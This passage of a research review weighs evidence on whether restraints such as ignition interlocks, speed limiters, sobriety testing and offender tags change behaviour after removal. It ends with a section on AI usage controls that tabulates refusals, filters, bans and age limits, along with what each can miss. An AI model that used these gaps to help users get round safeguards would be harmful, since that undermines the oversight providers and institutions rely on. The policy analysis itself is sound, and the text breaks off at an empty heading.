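The Florida and Dutch studies both found less reoffending after removal. Because some of their weaknesses differ, together they make a real benefit from treatment or counseling more likely than either would alone. The Florida estimate is probably too high, though, because the study left out drivers who failed treatment. Both studies together are still much weaker evidence than the randomized evidence that interlock programs reduce offending during the restriction.

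A randomized trial of treatment looks feasible. A state could assign drivers to treatment by lottery when they reach a third violation and count everyone, including those who drop out. The trial would need about 210 new offenses across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 32% reduction. At Florida's reoffense rates, that would require following roughly 1,300 drivers for two and a half years after removal, slightly fewer than the 1,446 in the Florida study. Detecting a 20% reduction would require a larger trial, with about 630 offenses.

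## Avoidance, other vehicles and side effects

An ignition interlock can fail to prevent drink-driving even if the device works perfectly. The driver may never install it, may defeat it by tampering, or may drink and then drive a car without one, which is called displacement. An interlock can also raise other risks, because people whose licenses would otherwise be suspended can legally drive.

### Drivers who never install the device

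Non-installation is very common and is the easiest of these failures to measure. Most of the figures below come from the California DMV's *Specific Deterrent Evaluation of the Ignition Interlock Pilot Program in California* (2016), which also summarizes results from other states. The figures for 2019–2021 come from *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024), an earlier, longer version of their 2026 paper.

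| Program | Group | Share who installed |
|---|---|---|
| California, four pilot counties from 2010 | First offenders | 46.7% |
| | Second offenders | 33.2% |
| | Third or later offenders | 15.7% |
| California, arrests in 2019–2021 | Everyone the law required to install | 25–27% within two years |
| Washington State after 2004 | First offenders below .15 | About a third |
| Florida after 2002 | Drivers who had finished their license revocation | 48–60% |
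| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | All offenders | 71% |

In the California pilot, the drivers with the longest records were the least likely to install a device, so an interlock law may have the least effect on the people who most need restraining.

Many other drivers are never ordered to install an interlock. In California, only about 22% of drink-driving arrests in 2019 led to an interlock requirement. About 73% of those arrested were convicted within two years, and the law at that time did not cover most first offenders. Judges also often failed to order interlocks. A 1993 state law required them to do so for all repeat offenders, but the California DMV reports that fewer than 20% received an order.

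Romosz and colleagues (2021) interviewed six people in upstate New York who had declined to install an interlock. According to the summary by Hedin and colleagues, the interviewees' main reasons were cost, stigma, distrust of the authorities and a belief that nobody would enforce the order. Several still drove their own or other people's cars, but they drove more carefully and tried to avoid the police.

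Six interviews are too few to show how common this is. But if many non-installers do the same, arrest records will miss more drink-driving by them than by other drivers, and comparisons based on arrests will understate the benefit of interlocks.

States can make refusal less attractive. In Santa Fe County, magistrates offered house arrest as the alternative to installation, even to people who said they had given up driving. According to California DMV, the installation rate was 71% there and 13% in other New Mexico courts. Hedin and colleagues report that the same evaluation found compliance of around 50% statewide, which leaves the size of the gap unclear. The two sources may be counting different groups of offenders. The Santa Fe policy ended when a district judge ruled that magistrates had no authority to impose house arrest for this purpose.

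California has used an incentive instead. Since 2019, a driver who installs an interlock soon after an arrest can avoid the automatic license suspension that normally begins 30 days later. The share of installations made before a conviction rose from under 1% before 2019 to 36% afterward. Figures in the 2024 report imply that more than 60% of the people who installed a device after an arrest in 2019–2021 were not required to, so the chance to keep driving legally probably led to more installations than the requirement did.

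The state also requires installers to cover 90% of the program's cost for drivers with household incomes at or below the federal poverty line, who pay the other 10%.

### Tampering and other cars

Early interlocks were easy to get around. Repeat tests, cameras and tamper logs now make this harder. Some recorders also log mileage and driving times. If an equipped car hardly moves for months, the driver may be using another one.

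Reliable tampering rates are hard to find, partly because most states do not monitor the data from the devices or consider attempts to alter them when deciding whether to restore a license, according to Hedin and colleagues. In the Maryland monitoring trial by Zador and colleagues, most recorded noncompliance was failed breath tests before starting the car, not attempts to bypass the device. Closer monitoring with penalties reduced noncompliance by 25% to 30%.

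DeYoung (2002) interviewed a small number of California drivers about their interlocks, and none reported trying to bypass them. Drivers have an obvious reason to deny doing so, and a successful bypass may leave no trace in the log. Still, the interviews suggest that tampering is a smaller problem than non-installation.

Driving a different vehicle requires no technical skill, and an interlock cannot detect it. Similarly, a block on one AI model has no effect on what a user does with another. The California pilot partly addressed this problem by requiring a device in every vehicle the driver owned or operated, but drivers could still borrow a car without one.

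The extent of displacement is also unknown. Drink-driving arrests during interlock orders would help to estimate it, particularly if the records showed which car each driver was using. Hedin and colleagues had the dates when California drivers installed and removed their devices, but did not report how many of the new arrests happened between those dates.

### Why the California pilot helped installers but not offenders as a whole

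From July 2010, four California counties (Alameda, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Tulare) required everyone convicted of drink-driving to install an interlock before getting a license back. The requirement lasted from 5 months for a first offense to 48 months for a fourth.

The California DMV evaluated the pilot using drivers who offended between July 2010 and June 2013. One analysis compared drivers who installed a device and obtained a restricted license with similar drivers whose licenses stayed suspended or revoked. The other, an intention-to-treat analysis, compared all offenders in the pilot counties with offenders in the rest of the state. Both used statistical matching and adjustment to make the groups more alike.

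The two analyses gave very different results. The table shows the hazard of a new drink-driving conviction, with figures converted where necessary to describe the installers or the pilot counties.

| Offenders | Installers, compared with suspended drivers | Everyone in the pilot counties, compared with other counties |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73% lower in days 1–182; 43% lower in days 183–365 | No significant difference |
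| Second | 67% lower in the first year; 60% lower in the second; no significant difference afterward | 12% higher |
| Third or later | About 71% lower over 42 months | No significant difference |

Low installation explains only part of the contrast. Suppose the interlock really reduced convictions among first offenders who installed it by 73% in the first half of the year and 43% in the second, and that installers and non-installers started with the same risk. Because 46.7% installed it, convictions among all first offenders would then have fallen by about 34% and 20%. The evaluation was sensitive enough to detect a 6% difference in crashes among the same drivers, so it would probably have detected a fall this large.

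A better explanation is that the installers were safer drivers from the start. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 offenders would install an interlock if required, and that without one 2% of them would reoffend, compared with 8% of the other 500, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50 reoffenders. If the interlock halves the installers' risk, the total falls to 5 + 40 = 45, a reduction of 10%. But 1% of installers would reoffend, compared with 8% of non-installers, so comparing the two groups would make the reduction look like almost 88%.

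Later California data suggest that this kind of selection is very strong. Among drivers arrested in 2019–2021, 2.1% to 2.8% of those who installed an interlock were arrested again for drink-driving within two years, compared with 10% to 12% of those who didn't, so the rate was more than 75% lower among installers. Hedin and colleagues used a method designed to remove selection and estimated that installing a device reduced new arrests by only 17%.

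That lower estimate applies only to drivers whose decision to install depended on the law, and they may respond differently from drivers who would have installed a device anyway. Even so, most of the raw difference is probably due to differences between the drivers who install a device and those who don't. The matching in the 2016 evaluation will have removed some of this bias, but it could not adjust directly for a driver's willingness to follow rules.

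The drop from 73% to 43% among first offenders also helps separate the device's effect from selection. Their orders lasted five months, so many of the devices had probably been removed by day 183. If all of them had been, and the interlock had no lasting effect, the 43% would be entirely due to selection, and the device itself would account for a reduction of about 53% in the first half of the year. This estimate is rough, because some drivers installed the device late and still had it in the second half.

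Another reason for the weak overall result is that many offenders elsewhere in California had suspended licenses, and suspension also reduces driving. The pilot replaced some suspensions with interlocks, so its overall effect depended on how the two measures compared.

The pilot may also have pushed some people out of the licensing system. DeYoung argued in a 2013 paper that adding conditions can discourage offenders from trying to get their licenses back. They may then drive illegally, without interlocks or other licensing controls.

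Differences between the counties could also have affected the comparison. For instance, heavier policing in the pilot counties could produce more convictions for the same amount of drink-driving. That might explain the 12% higher hazard among second offenders, which would be an unexpected effect of an interlock.

But Chapman, Oulad Daoud and Masten (2015) also compared conviction rates before and during the pilot. After adjusting for changes in other counties, they found no significant fall in first, second or later drink-driving convictions per 100,000 licensed drivers.

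### The 2019 policy switch

The 2019 statewide law that replaced the pilot loosened the rules for most first offenders in the four pilot counties and tightened them in the other 54. Hedin and colleagues studied this switch using data on 947,765 drink-driving arrests between 2014 and 2021, each followed for two years. The last column of the table is the change in the 54 counties minus the change in the four pilot counties.

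| Within two years of arrest | 54 counties, before and after | Four pilot counties, before and after | Relative change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed an interlock | 6.0% → 15.3% | 30.6% → 14.8% | +25.1 |
| New drink-driving arrest | 8.8% → 9.9% | 7.6% → 9.1% | −0.42 |
| Any crash | 6.8% → 8.2% | 7.4% → 9.4% | −0.57 |
| Crash with injury | 3.1% → 3.8% | 3.5% → 4.4% | −0.18 |

Reoffending rose in both groups of counties, probably in part because of riskier driving during the pandemic. But it rose less where interlocks became more common.

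To estimate the effect per installation, the researchers divided the relative change in each outcome by the relative change in installation. For new arrests, this gives a reduction of 0.42 ÷ 0.251, or about 1.7 percentage points. They estimated that 10% of drivers would have been arrested again if nobody had installed an interlock, which is about 17% fewer. The same method gives reductions of 26% for crashes (25% in the paper's introduction) and 17% for crashes with injuries.

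The method assumes that reoffending in the two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without the policy change. There were also only four pilot counties, with Los Angeles by far the largest. The main estimate for new arrests has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 28%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats each arrest as independent even though the policy changed for whole counties at once.

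The estimate also includes the effect of avoiding a license suspension, which the data cannot separate from the effect of the interlock itself. Many of the new installers in the 54 counties chose an interlock so that they could keep driving.

### How long the device was in the car

The 17% reduction covers the two years after an arrest, and the analysis counts anyone who had an interlock for any part of that period as an installer. CalSTA (2025), California's state transportation agency, notes that the new offenses and crashes may or may not have happened while a device was installed.

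Hedin and colleagues do not report what share of the two years the device was in the car, but other details allow a rough estimate. The median wait from offense to installation was nine months before 2019 and six months afterward. A first offender in the pilot who waited nine months and kept the device for the required five would have had it for about 21% of the two years. A second offender after 2019 who waited six months and kept it for a year would have had it for 50%.

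If the interlock worked only while installed, and offenses were spread evenly over the two years, it would have to reduce offenses by about 34% to 80% while installed to produce a 17% overall reduction. Most other evaluations found effects in a similar range. The California result is therefore compatible with an effect that ends when the interlock is removed, and is not evidence that the effect lasts longer.

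The timing of the new arrests is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The gap between the two groups of counties was close to zero for about the first six months, when few drivers had a device. It then widened, and leveled off in the second year. If installing an interlock had changed drivers' behavior permanently, the gap should have kept widening for longer. But some drivers were still installing devices in the second year, so the pattern is hard to interpret. CalSTA has suggested further study of what happens after removal.

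### From one driver to a whole law

Even if an interlock reduces a driver's reoffending by 17%, an interlock law will reduce reoffending overall by much less when few drivers install one. About 15% of California's drink-driving arrests after 2019 led to an installation. Hedin and colleagues calculate that interlocks therefore reduced new arrests among all arrested drivers by about 2.5%. At the pilot counties' earlier installation rate of 31%, the reduction would have been about 5%.

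The 2.5% figure compares the current situation with one in which nobody has an interlock, so it does not measure the effect of the 2019 change. Statewide installation rose by only 2.9 percentage points, from 12.3% to 15.2%, because a fall in four counties partly offset the increase in the other 54. On the same assumptions, this rise would reduce new arrests by about 0.5%.

Washington State's results are more encouraging. In 2003, the state moved responsibility for issuing interlock orders from the courts to the licensing department, and in 2004 it extended the orders to first offenders with alcohol levels below .15. McCartt, Leaf and colleagues (2013) found that reoffending in this group fell by an estimated 12% over two years, although only about a third installed a device, according to the California DMV's summary. Reoffending among all first offenders fell by 11%.

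If the whole 12% reduction came from the drivers who installed interlocks, and they had started with average risk, their own reoffending must have fallen by about 36%. That is plausible while a device is in the car but seems high for a two-year average, and it is about twice the later California estimate. Other changes in Washington may have contributed to the reduction. The threat of an interlock may also have deterred some drivers who never installed one.

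In 2009, Washington began letting drivers avoid license suspension by installing an ignition interlock right after arrest, and in 2011 it introduced compliance-based removal. Each reform brought more installations and a shorter wait, but most Washington drivers with an interlock order still have no device. There was also some evidence that drivers avoided the requirement by pleading guilty to reckless driving instead.

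### Do interlocks increase crashes?

The 2016 California evaluation found that first offenders with an interlock had about the same crash risk as suspended drivers for the first 99 days after conviction. Their crash hazard was 1.57 times that of suspended drivers in days 100 to 199, and 1.98 times for the rest of the year. Second offenders with an interlock also had more crashes than suspended drivers, and their hazard was 2.16 times as high after the second year. About 35% to just over 40% of the crashes in the study killed or injured someone.

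The simplest explanation is that drivers with a valid license drive more. An interlock does not prevent speeding, distracted driving or driving on drugs, and people convicted of drink-driving may be riskier than average even when sober. A driver who swaps a suspension for an interlock may therefore drive drunk less often but crash more.

An earlier evaluation by DeYoung, Tashima and Masten (2005) fits this explanation. People caught driving on a license suspended for drink-driving had 24% fewer crashes in one analysis, and 42% fewer in another, if a court ordered them to use an interlock or restricted them to driving with one. But in a separate group of offenders, those who installed an interlock had 84% more crashes than those who didn't. Many people with an order probably never installed an interlock and drove less, or more carefully, while their licenses remained suspended.

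Some of the apparent increase may come from how California counts crashes. About 40% of crash records come from drivers or their insurers, with no police report, according to Hedin and colleagues. Suspended drivers have good reason not to report a crash. If they reported none of the crashes that lack a police report, but crashed as often as the installers, the installers' recorded crash rate would be about 1.67 times theirs. But underreporting should also have produced a difference in the first 99 days, unless few of the installers were driving again by then, so it probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

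The California DMV argued that crashes should count for more than reoffending, because the purpose of preventing drink-driving is to prevent deaths and injuries. It recommended studying programs that combine a period of suspension with an interlock, which seems sensible. However, its comparison leaves out the benefit of being able to drive to work, and the DMV could not tell which crashes involved alcohol or were the fault of the driver with the interlock.

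Hedin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that interlocks reduced crashes by 26%. The results may differ because the two evaluations compared drivers who installed interlocks with different groups. In 2016, the comparison drivers had suspended or revoked licenses throughout. After 2019, a first offender without an interlock could get a restricted license after 30 days and drive to work, so drivers without interlocks often still did some legal driving.

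The 26% figure is also open to doubt. The paper's abstract describes the crashes as alcohol-related, but its main tables count all crashes. An interlock should reduce alcohol-related crashes more than any other kind, yet a separate analysis of crashes that police recorded as involving alcohol found no reduction. That result is not conclusive, because information on drinking was missing for at least 40% of crashes.

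The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. It implies that installing a device prevented 2.3 crashes per 100 drivers, but only about 1.9 per 100 arrested drivers had a crash in which police recorded alcohol. Among repeat offenders, it implies a fall of about 70% in all crashes, with no significant fall in new drink-driving arrests. It seems more likely that crash trends differed between the two groups of counties for some other reason, such as changes in traffic during the pandemic. The estimate for new arrests depends on the same assumption of parallel trends, so it also warrants some caution.

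Hedin and colleagues take some reassurance from studies of state laws. These studies estimate a law's effect on a whole state, while the California estimate is of a device's effect on a driver who installs one. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes in states that required interlocks for all offenders, and Teoh and colleagues (2021) found a 26% reduction. At California's installation rate, a 26% reduction per installer means only about 3.9% fewer crashes among arrested drivers, and a much smaller reduction among all drivers. If the state studies are right, interlock laws must work mainly by deterring people who have never had a device.

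## Speed limiters, sobriety testing and other restraints that were switched off

Studies of what people do after speed limiters, alcohol testing and electronic tags end have broadly similar results to those for ignition interlocks. Behavior improves while the restraint is in place, and much of the improvement then disappears. The clearest exceptions are two trials that coached or paid people without blocking anything, but these followed people for only a few weeks afterward.

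### Speed limiters in British cars

The device most similar to the interlock is a speed limiter linked to a digital map of speed limits. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, report four British trials with 79 drivers in total. Each driver used a Skoda fitted with the limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last.

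*Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a speed limiter that stopped the accelerator from taking the car past the limit and could also brake gently downhill. But drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pushing the pedal to the floor.

The table shows the share of distance that drivers covered above the speed limit.

| Road | Month 1, limiter off | Months 2–5, limiter on | Month 6, limiter off |
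|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

These reductions look modest partly because the system let cars drift slightly over the limit. The system had more effect on fast driving. On 30 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph, then rose back to 34.8.

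About a tenth of the reduction in speeding carried over to the last month on 30 mph roads, and none did on the other three types of road. Speeding did not differ significantly between the first and last months on any type of road, so there is no good evidence of a rebound either. Some of the four trials did show carry-over when analyzed separately, and Carsten and colleagues saw signs that very high speeds on 70 mph roads stayed rarer.

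The trials had no comparison group, so the drivers' first month has to serve as the estimate of how they would have driven without a limiter. That month may be unusual, because the drivers were new to the car and knew it was recording them. The one-month follow-up is also short, though this matters less when the effect has already gone. The trials' strength is that the cars logged speed over 570,660 km, so the result does not depend on a few arrests.

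The logs and observations also suggest that so little carried over because the limiter controlled speed for the drivers, which gave them little practice at doing it themselves over the four months. Many drivers kept to the limit by watching the speedometer when the limiter was off, but most relied on the feel of the accelerator when it was on.

Drivers overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience with it, whereas drivers with alcohol interlocks have fewer lockouts over time. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed used the override more than others did. Overriding was most common on 70 mph roads, where drivers did it for 16% of the distance. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most need the system tend to use it least.

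### When attitudes and behavior disagree

Logs from the final month, when the limiter was off, show that the British drivers sped about as much as before. Their questionnaire answers suggest a much more successful program. Their intention to speed was significantly lower at the end of the trial than at the start, and lowest after that final month. Their self-reported errors and violations also kept falling after the researchers switched off the limiter.

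Someone who had only interviewed these drivers would have concluded that the limiter changed them. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures carry-over by self-report, including the New York interviews with interlock users.

After using the limiter, drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good. Carsten and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers came to enjoy speeding more. Being held back may have made speeding more attractive, though it is hard to be sure without a comparison group.

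A larger Swedish trial provides little evidence about what happens when a speed limiter is switched off. Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues equipped 284 cars in Lund with an "active accelerator" for 5 to 11 months and logged driving before and after they activated it. That comparison can show how a limiter works in daily use, but testing whether its effects last would require a further period with it switched off.

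### Repeat speeders

The British drivers were volunteers, and nearly half of them had no particular intention to speed. Lawmakers are more interested in repeat speeding offenders. In 2025, Virginia passed a law that lets judges order limiters for drivers convicted of going over 100 mph, starting in July 2026. Washington State passed a limiter law the same year that takes effect in 2029.

These laws make limiters much more like interlocks, with a court order, a fixed term and a removal date. A court is unlikely to accept a device that the driver can cancel with a button, so a compulsory limiter would probably have a larger effect while installed than the British results show. Those results give no reason to expect much effect after the limiter is removed. If Virginia keeps good records, researchers could compare drivers just above and just below the 100 mph threshold after the devices come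 out.

An earlier Maryland study for NHTSA, *Investigation of the Use and Feasibility of Speed Warning Systems*, tested a milder restraint on this group, recruiting drivers with at least three speeding violations in three years. After two weeks of ordinary driving, an in-car system warned them when they drove too fast, for about four weeks in most cases and eight in others. The researchers then turned off the warnings and kept monitoring silently for two weeks, or four for drivers who had received the longer treatment.

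This study tests what happens when the restraint is removed for repeat speeders, the relevant group, but the silent phase is too short to distinguish a lasting change from one that wears off over a couple of months. The drivers had also volunteered, which many repeat speeders would not do.

Some evidence suggests that the worst speeders are the first to relapse. A campaign on a Maryland road combined roadside signs that displayed drivers' speeds with wider lane markings and publicity. According to IIHS's *Multipronged anti-speeding effort succeeds in slowing traffic*, average speeds after the signs came down were only 2% lower than before the program. The odds that a driver was speeding at all were 37% lower, but the odds of going more than 10 mph over the limit were 12% higher. The effect therefore lasted among ordinary drivers but not among the most dangerous ones, which resembles the split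 between first-time and repeat offenders in some interlock studies.

### Frequent alcohol testing in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program targets drinking instead of driving. Participants must abstain from alcohol and take a breath test at a police or sheriff's office every morning and evening, or wear an ankle bracelet that tests their sweat every half hour. Anyone who fails or misses a test goes to jail straight away, typically for a night or two.

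The sobriety testing program does not physically stop participants from drinking. It makes a small punishment almost certain and almost immediate, so any effect it has comes almost entirely from deterrence rather than incapacitation. Participants passed more than 99% of their tests, but the tests can miss some drinking, because someone who has a few drinks after the morning test can be sober again by evening.

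Kilmer and Midgette (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, studied people arrested for a second or third drink-driving offense. Judges chose who entered the sobriety testing program, so simply comparing participants with others would be misleading. The researchers instead used differences in when counties adopted the program, because similar offenders could have different chances of entering it depending on where and when they were arrested. Twelve months after the arrest, participants were 49% less likely to have been arrested again for any offense or to have had their probation revoked.

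The paper also found substantial reductions at 24 and 36 months, although their precision depended on the statistical model. RAND's *Frequent Alcohol Testing Lowers the Likelihood Offenders Will Be Rearrested* (2020) describes the trend as continuing into the second and third years. These figures are cumulative, so a person arrested in month 3 still counts as arrested in month 36, and the trend does not by itself show that the effect lasted after testing ended.

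An earlier version of the study, *Using Certainty and Celerity to Deter Crime* (Kilmer and Midgette, 2017), gives enough detail to separate the years. It used a somewhat larger sample and reported reductions of 49%, 35% and 26% at the three dates. The percentages in the first two rows below follow from those figures.

| New arrest or revocation within | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
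| Participants | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| Non-participants | 28% | 39% | 45% |
| Gap in percentage points | 13.7 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Nearly all of the gap between participants and non-participants opened in the first year. In the second year, about 11 of every 100 people in each group had their first new arrest or revocation. In the third, about 8 of every 100 participants and 6 of every 100 non-participants did. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if participation first suppressed arrests and revocations, and participants then returned to the non-participants' rate.

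But this calculation is rough, because the sample may differ slightly between the three dates and because more high-risk people remained among the participants after the first year, which makes their later rates look worse. Among people with no new arrest or revocation in the first year, the second-year rates were about 13% for participants and 16% for the others, so a modest lasting effect remains possible. APPAM's *Criminal Deterrence*, a summary from the US association for public policy research, reports a similar decline for third-time offenders, from 52% to 38% to 33%.

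The first-year results are more encouraging. The median stay in the program was 109 days for participants on twice-daily breath tests and 180 days for those with bracelets. If rearrests were spread evenly over the year, preventing all of them for 109 days would reduce the annual total by only 30%. The actual reduction was 49%, so some of the effect probably outlasted the testing by several months. This inference is weaker if rearrests cluster soon after the original arrest, as they may well do. It is also weaker because judges kept struggling participants in the program longer, so the average stay was probably longer than the median.

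Kilmer and Midgette expected the deterrent effect to fade after participation, and that seems the best reading of their results. The effect appears to have lasted for months, but there is little sign of it after a year or two.

Evidence from neighboring North Dakota is more positive. UGPTI, a transportation research institute, found that the program there reduced drink-driving recidivism by 29.7% in the 60 days after a citation, 34.2% in the first year and 39.5% over two years. The cumulative reduction could grow in the second year only if participants were still offending less, though some may still have been in the program then. The result also depends on how similar the control group was to the participants. Midgette (2021), in *Can novel 'swift-certain-fair' programs work outside of pioneering jurisdictions*, concludes that the approach also appears to work in Montana, so at least the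 short-term effect does not depend on enthusiasm for the program in a single state.

### Alcohol tags in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales can order an offender to abstain from alcohol for up to 120 days and wear an ankle tag that tests sweat every 30 minutes. The order is for people whose offending involves alcohol but who are not dependent on it. A positive reading alerts the probation service, and the offender may have to return to court, whereas in South Dakota a positive test automatically leads to a night in a cell.

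People wearing an alcohol tag complied on over 97% of monitored days, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Offenders* (2026). That figure excludes any drinking after the tag is removed, and a review by the Sentencing Academy (2025) notes that little is known about this.

The evidence on reoffending is mixed. According to the review, two evaluations of the London pilots compared tag wearers with matched offenders and found no effect on reoffending over periods of up to a year, although very few wearers had a new arrest or charge while the tag was on. This suggests that the tag suppresses offending only while it is worn. The average order lasted only about 67 days, so most of a one-year follow-up covers time without the tag.

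A later national study by Lightowlers found that offenders with an abstinence order were 33% less likely to reappear in court for a new offense. This is the only result in the review that points to a lasting effect, and it is not very persuasive because the follow-up included the weeks when offenders wore the tag. The data also came mainly from pilot areas, which may have supervised people more closely than usual.

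Selection is the bigger worry, because courts give treatment orders to dependent drinkers and abstinence orders to people who are not dependent. If the study could not fully adjust for how much people drank, its results would make tags look better and treatment look worse than they are. ADR UK's *Enforced alcohol abstinence* (2024) reports that the same study found more reoffending among people with alcohol treatment orders than among comparable offenders. Selection could bias that finding too, so I don't treat it as strong evidence against the benefit of treatment in Florida's interlock program.

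### Curfew tags, during and after

Curfew tags, which do not monitor alcohol, provide a better test of removal. Offenders on a curfew wear an ankle tag that communicates with a unit in their home, which reports when they are out during curfew hours. Brunton-Smith (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, matched tagged offenders with similar untagged ones sentenced between 2014 and 2018, and counted reconvictions separately for each period. The first column covers the median time that people wore a tag.

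| Reconvicted, tagged v untagged | Usual tag period | Whole sentence | Year after sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community order | 17% v 22% (83 days) | 24% v 31% | 39% v 38% |
| Suspended prison sentence | 15% v 18% (140 days) | 24% v 27% | 30% v 33% |

For offenders on community orders, the benefit of tagging grew until the sentence ended and then stopped. Tagged offenders were also more likely to complete other requirements, such as unpaid work, so the tag may have helped them comply with the whole sentence without changing their behaviour afterwards.

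For suspended sentences, some of the effect lasted. Reconvictions were about 17% lower during the tag period and 9% lower in the year after the sentence, a carry-over share of just over half. The longer tag period might explain the difference between the two types of sentence, but differences between the offenders might also explain it, since tag lengths were not randomly assigned.

The later comparison is probably biased against the tags. More untagged offenders reoffended during their sentences, and some of them would have spent part of the following year in prison, where they could not commit a new offense in the community. Brunton-Smith acknowledges this. Because of this bias, the result for community orders does not rule out a small lasting benefit. Matching may also have missed some differences between the groups.

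The tagging system does not punish breaches as swiftly as South Dakota does. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) found that the contractor need not send officials the details of a breach until 29 to 53 hours after it happens, and that nobody knows how many breaches lead to enforcement. In March 2026, the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag, roughly 24% of all cases that required one. These problems came after the offenders in Brunton-Smith's study, but they mean that a future evaluation could find little effect because many people had never worn the device, as with interlocks.

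### Feedback and rewards

Two randomized trials instead left people free to do as they liked. In *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,653 customers of an American car insurer who often held their phones while driving. For ten weeks, one group received a phone mount, tips and weekly goals, and competed with other drivers. A second group did the same and could also win money. A control group received only information about the risks.

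Drivers with the goals and competition used handheld phones 20.5% less than the control group, and those who could also win money used them 27.6% less. These reductions carried over almost fully into the remaining 25 to 65 days of monitoring. The comparison is fair because drivers were randomly assigned to the groups.

The removal was incomplete, though. Drivers kept the phone mount, which made it easier to leave the phone alone, and they knew that their insurer was still recording their driving. Both would help sustain the effect even if the drivers' motives had not changed.

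Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested rewards on about 2,000 American smartphone users. For three weeks, some participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media, browsers and YouTube. While the payments lasted, they used these apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that, or about 34% and 21% of the original reduction.

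The researchers interpret this as habit formation, since using an app less now reduces the wish to use it later.

### A restraint that the public rejected

Sometimes a restraint ends because people won't tolerate it. Under a US federal rule, most cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated these interlocks, and many disabled them. In October 1974, Congress prohibited the government from requiring interlocks and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds.

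The public has probably tolerated alcohol interlocks better than the seat-belt interlock largely because an alcohol interlock restrains someone whom a court has already found at fault, while the seat-belt interlock restrained everyone who bought a new car. Experience with a device may also make people more tolerant of it. After the British speed-limiter trials, 62% of participants approved of requiring limiters in all new vehicles, and 56% approved of making all drivers use them. But the participants were volunteers with an override button, and those who intended to speed were less satisfied with the limiter.

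### Which features go with carry-over

The most plausible pattern is that a restraint's effect lasts longer when people have to control themselves. The speed limiter controlled the car for the driver, and almost none of its effect remained once it was switched off. In the phone and social media trials, people had to restrain themselves every time, and some of the effect lasted. Participants in 24/7 Sobriety also had to keep themselves sober, and the benefit seems to have outlasted the testing by some months. An alcohol interlock falls in between, because it prevents the drunk trip but leaves the driver to plan around the device.

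This fits the idea that people keep what they have practiced, but the comparison rests on one set of limiter trials and two reward trials. The studies also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. The reward trials involved ordinary people and minor habits, while most of the others involved offenders, many of them heavy drinkers. Phone sensors can detect a small lasting effect that arrest records would miss. Follow-up after the rewards ended lasted six weeks in one trial and about two months at most in the other, compared with a year or more for the curfew tags and many of the interlocks.

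Swift and certain punishment clearly helps while it is in force, but the South Dakota figures are not good evidence that it produces more lasting change than a slower system. The evidence for longer restraints is also weak. In the curfew study, more of the effect persisted after the longer tag period, and UGPTI found that longer periods in North Dakota's program had stronger deterrent effects. But in both cases the courts decided who got the longer terms, so those people may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

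A direct test would randomly assign similar people to either a block on a behavior or a reward for avoiding it, then remove both on the same day. Allcott and colleagues came close to this, because they also let some participants set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits reduced use by about 16%, but the tool stayed available until the experiment ended, so the trial did not test what would happen if it were removed.

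## AI usage controls and what users do when stopped

An AI usage control is any limit that an AI provider, employer, school or state puts on what people can do with an AI system. Many of these controls are easier to avoid than an ignition interlock, because a user can switch to another AI model within seconds if one refuses a request. Researchers have asked people how they feel about refusals, and have measured some of what people in Italy did when the country blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But no published study appears to have followed the same users after an AI control ended, so nobody knows how much of its effect would last.

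### Where each control acts

To use an AI model, a person needs a device and a network that allow the service, and usually an account. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model. The model may then decline to answer, and another filter may check any answer before the user sees it.

| Control | Who imposes it | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Provider | Makes the model decline a request | Harmful requests that look harmless |
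| Input or output filter | Provider | Blocks a request or answer, or sends the request to a weaker model | Anything the filter misclassifies |
| Account warning or ban | Provider | Warns the user or closes the account | New accounts and accounts in other people's names |
| Age limit | Provider or state | Keeps minors out or gives them a restricted version | Minors who pass as adults |
| Workplace, school or national ban | Employer, school or state | Forbids a service or blocks it on a network or in a country | Personal devices and connections through other countries |
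| Verified access | Provider | Relaxes some safeguards for approved users | Misuse by people who pass the check |

A trained refusal comes from the model itself. The developer rewards the model during training for declining certain kinds of requests, and it then tends to decline similar ones. The model usually has access only to the conversation, so it can't check who is asking or why.

A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. The provider can tighten or loosen it without retraining the main model, so filters are the easiest of these controls to change.

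Refusals and filters work mainly by blocking misuse (incapacitation). A refused user loses only a few seconds and can try again at once, whereas a driver whose car won't start because of a lockout may be stranded. Account bans are more likely to deter a user from trying again (specific deterrence), because a user who has been warned could lose their account. How much that loss matters depends on how easily they can open another.

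### One model with two sets of safeguards

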